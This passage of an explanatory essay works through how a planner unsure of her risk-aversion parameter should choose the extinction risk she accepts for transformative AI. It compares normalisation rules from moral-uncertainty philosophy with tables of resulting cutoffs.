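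Gan also describes a policy that keeps both promises once productivity reaches about 69 percent of the assumed level. At that threshold, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Gan doesn't convert lost services and catastrophe risk into a single measure, so the result doesn't depend on γ. But the threshold is relative to a productivity level that nobody has measured and that comes from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

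Near a reversal point the two options are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. If the planner with γ = 2 accepts the gamble at a risk of 5 percent, just over her cutoff, she lowers expected welfare by 0.13 percent. If the risk is really 10 percent, she lowers it by 5.4 percent. The two possible mistakes can also lead to losses of different sizes. In the first model, a log-utility planner runs the technology for 40 years because she believes the yearly risk is 1 percent. If the risk is really 2 percent, she loses a quarter of expected welfare. If she instead leaves the technology off and the risk is really 1 percent, she misses a gain of 12 percent.

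### When γ itself is uncertain

A planner who is unsure of γ might spread her confidence over several values and maximise the average of the resulting utilities, as she would with any other uncertainty. This fails for infinite consumption, because log utility is then infinite, and so is the average, however little confidence she has in log utility. A one-in-a-billion credence is enough to make her accept any risk short of certain extinction.

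Philosophers face the same problem when they ask how to act without knowing which moral theory is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes how a small credence in a theory that attaches extreme importance to one choice can determine the whole decision. It uses the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes determine what to do.

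A cap on utility removes the infinity but exposes a second difficulty. Suppose the planner puts 10 percent of her confidence in log utility that stops rising at a million times today's consumption, and 90 percent in γ = 2. If society rejects the technology, consumption stays at today's level for ever. If society adopts it and survives, consumption is infinite. Both functions give today's life a utility of 6, and the most they can ever give is 19.8 and 7. So

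average utility without the technology = 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6

average utility with it = 0.1 × 19.8 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.28

P* = 1 − 6/8.28 = 27.5 percent

Now suppose she first divides each function by its own maximum, so that the best possible life counts as 1 under both:

average utility without the technology = 0.1 × (6/19.8) + 0.9 × (6/7) = 0.80

average utility with it = 1

P* = 1 − 0.80 = 20 percent

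Multiplying a utility function by a constant doesn't change any choice it recommends, so observing people's choices can't reveal the right constant. The constant matters only when someone adds two functions together, here γ = 2 utility and capped log utility. Since both functions set death at zero, the constant is the only free parameter. Changing it can move the person's cutoff anywhere between 14 percent (γ = 2 alone) and 70 percent (capped log utility alone), even though their beliefs stay the same.

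The next table shows six ways of fixing it. The last column uses 10 percent growth instead of infinite consumption, as in Jones's second model, where log utility needs no cap.

| What the two functions are made to agree on | P* for infinite consumption | P* for 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of an extra dollar to someone on $4,000 a year | 56% | 25% |
| Worth of an extra dollar to someone on $40,000 | 27.5% | 9.7% |
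| Worth of an extra dollar to someone on $400,000 | 16% | 5.4% |
| Distance from death to the best result on offer | 20% | 8.0% |
| Distance from life without the technology to the best result | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| Variance across death, no technology and the best result | 20% | 8.3% |

With γ = 2 alone, the cutoff for 10 percent growth is 4.9 percent. Under the scaling in the second row, a one-in-ten credence in log utility doubles this cutoff, and so does cutting the death rate by a tenth.

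### Why no scaling is neutral

This problem has the same form in economics and philosophy. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) compares it with the old puzzle of whether one person prefers coffee to tea more strongly than another prefers beer to vodka. Its example for moral theories compares total utilitarianism, which values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, with average utilitarianism, which values the average. If the two theories are scaled to match in worlds with a single inhabitant, then in a world of billions the stakes are vastly higher under total utilitarianism, and almost every decision follows it. If they are scaled to match in worlds with 10^100 people, almost every decision follows average utilitarianism instead. The first three rows of the table show the same effect on a smaller scale.

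One response is to match the two functions on something whose value shouldn't depend on which theory is true. The obvious candidate is an ordinary life today. Both functions value it at six years of consumption, and they disagree only about lives that nobody has yet lived. This seems the best argument for matching them at $40,000, but it does little to stop log utility from dominating the planner's decision. If log utility stops increasing at 10^80 times today's consumption instead of a million times, her cutoff rises from 27.5 to 76 percent, even though her confidence in log utility is still only one in ten.

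Another response is to give each theory an "equal say", so that its influence depends on its credibility and not on how high the stakes are under it. One way to do this is to divide each function by its maximum. This limits log utility's influence well, since the cutoff stays below 23 percent even with a cap of 10^80. However, it doesn't work for uncapped log utility, the case that caused the original problem, because that function has no maximum.

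Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject it for a different reason. They imagine someone with 1 percent confidence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 percent in a utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones. If the two theories' ranges are set equal, one lie is as bad as falling from the top of that scale to the bottom, so she may not lie to a murderer to save her family. The range depends only on the two extremes, not on where ordinary choices fall between them.

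They prefer to equalise the variance, which depends on every option. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a variance over all possible options requires a weight for each one, and that there may be no principled way to choose the weights. The table's last row weights three results equally, and if the planner leaves out death, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 20 to 15.5 percent. In the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, somebody who worked on the project with them concedes that the search failed in a certain sense.

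### Ways around the problem

Averaging the cutoffs implicitly chooses a scale for the utility functions, even though the cutoffs are all probabilities and need no common unit. With 10 percent weight on capped log utility and 90 percent on γ = 2, the average is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 14, or about 20 percent. The planner gets exactly the same result by dividing each function by its maximum. This is because each cutoff is measured relative to welfare with the technology, so averaging them treats a successful technology as equally good under every function.

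This scale also changes with the technologies available. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that any method that rescales for each decision separately can produce cycles, recommending A over B, B over C, and C over A. They would set the scale once, across all the decisions a person might face, but they admit that this is much harder to apply. Even then, Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, several approaches that avoid comparing theories directly, including variance scaling, can lead a person to make a series of choices that is worse in expectation according to every theory she takes seriously.

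Most modellers use only the most probable γ, an approach philosophers call My Favourite Theory. The planner would then accept a 14 percent existential risk in exchange for infinite consumption whether her confidence in γ = 2 was 90 percent or 51 percent. The method also depends on how she divides up the possible values of γ. Because γ can take any value, she may have very little confidence in even the most probable one. The proposal to ignore any γ whose credence is too small has the same problem. She might drop 0.98, 0.99 and 1 individually, even though she thinks γ is quite likely to be near 1.

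A worst-case rule avoids the scaling problem. *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2013) describes a person who is unsure how risk-averse to be. For each utility function she takes seriously, she works out the certain amount of money that would be as good as the gamble, and she values the gamble at the lowest of these amounts. Because the amounts are all in money, she never has to add one function's utility to another's.

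The rule is for gambles over money, but it extends easily to gambles that include death. The planner accepts a gamble only if every utility function accepts it. Suppose infinite consumption comes with a 20 percent risk of extinction. Under capped log utility, this gamble is as good as having 19,000 times today's consumption for certain. At γ = 2, it is as good as having only 0.71 times today's consumption, so she refuses. The highest extinction risk she accepts in exchange for infinite consumption is 14 percent.

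The rule's weakness is that it doesn't account for how confident she is in each utility function. The cutoff would be 14 percent even if she had only 1 percent confidence in γ = 2. It falls to 7.7 percent if she also includes γ = 3, and to 1.8 percent if she includes a value as high as γ = 10. The most cautious function now determines the answer, whereas before the danger was that the least cautious one would. The dispute is then about which functions to include.

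Reporting the range of cutoffs requires fewer assumptions than any of these rules, and it is often enough to decide. For 10 percent growth with no change in death rates, every planner with γ between 1 and 2 accepts a risk below 4.9 percent and refuses one above 36 percent, so no scaling is needed for those risks. Between 4.9 and 36 percent, the planner has to choose a scale and should say which one she chose. The median estimates of 5 and 10 percent in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites both fall in this range. At 5 percent, every scaling in the table favours accepting, though two do so only narrowly. At 10 percent, only matching the functions at $4,000 a year favours accepting.
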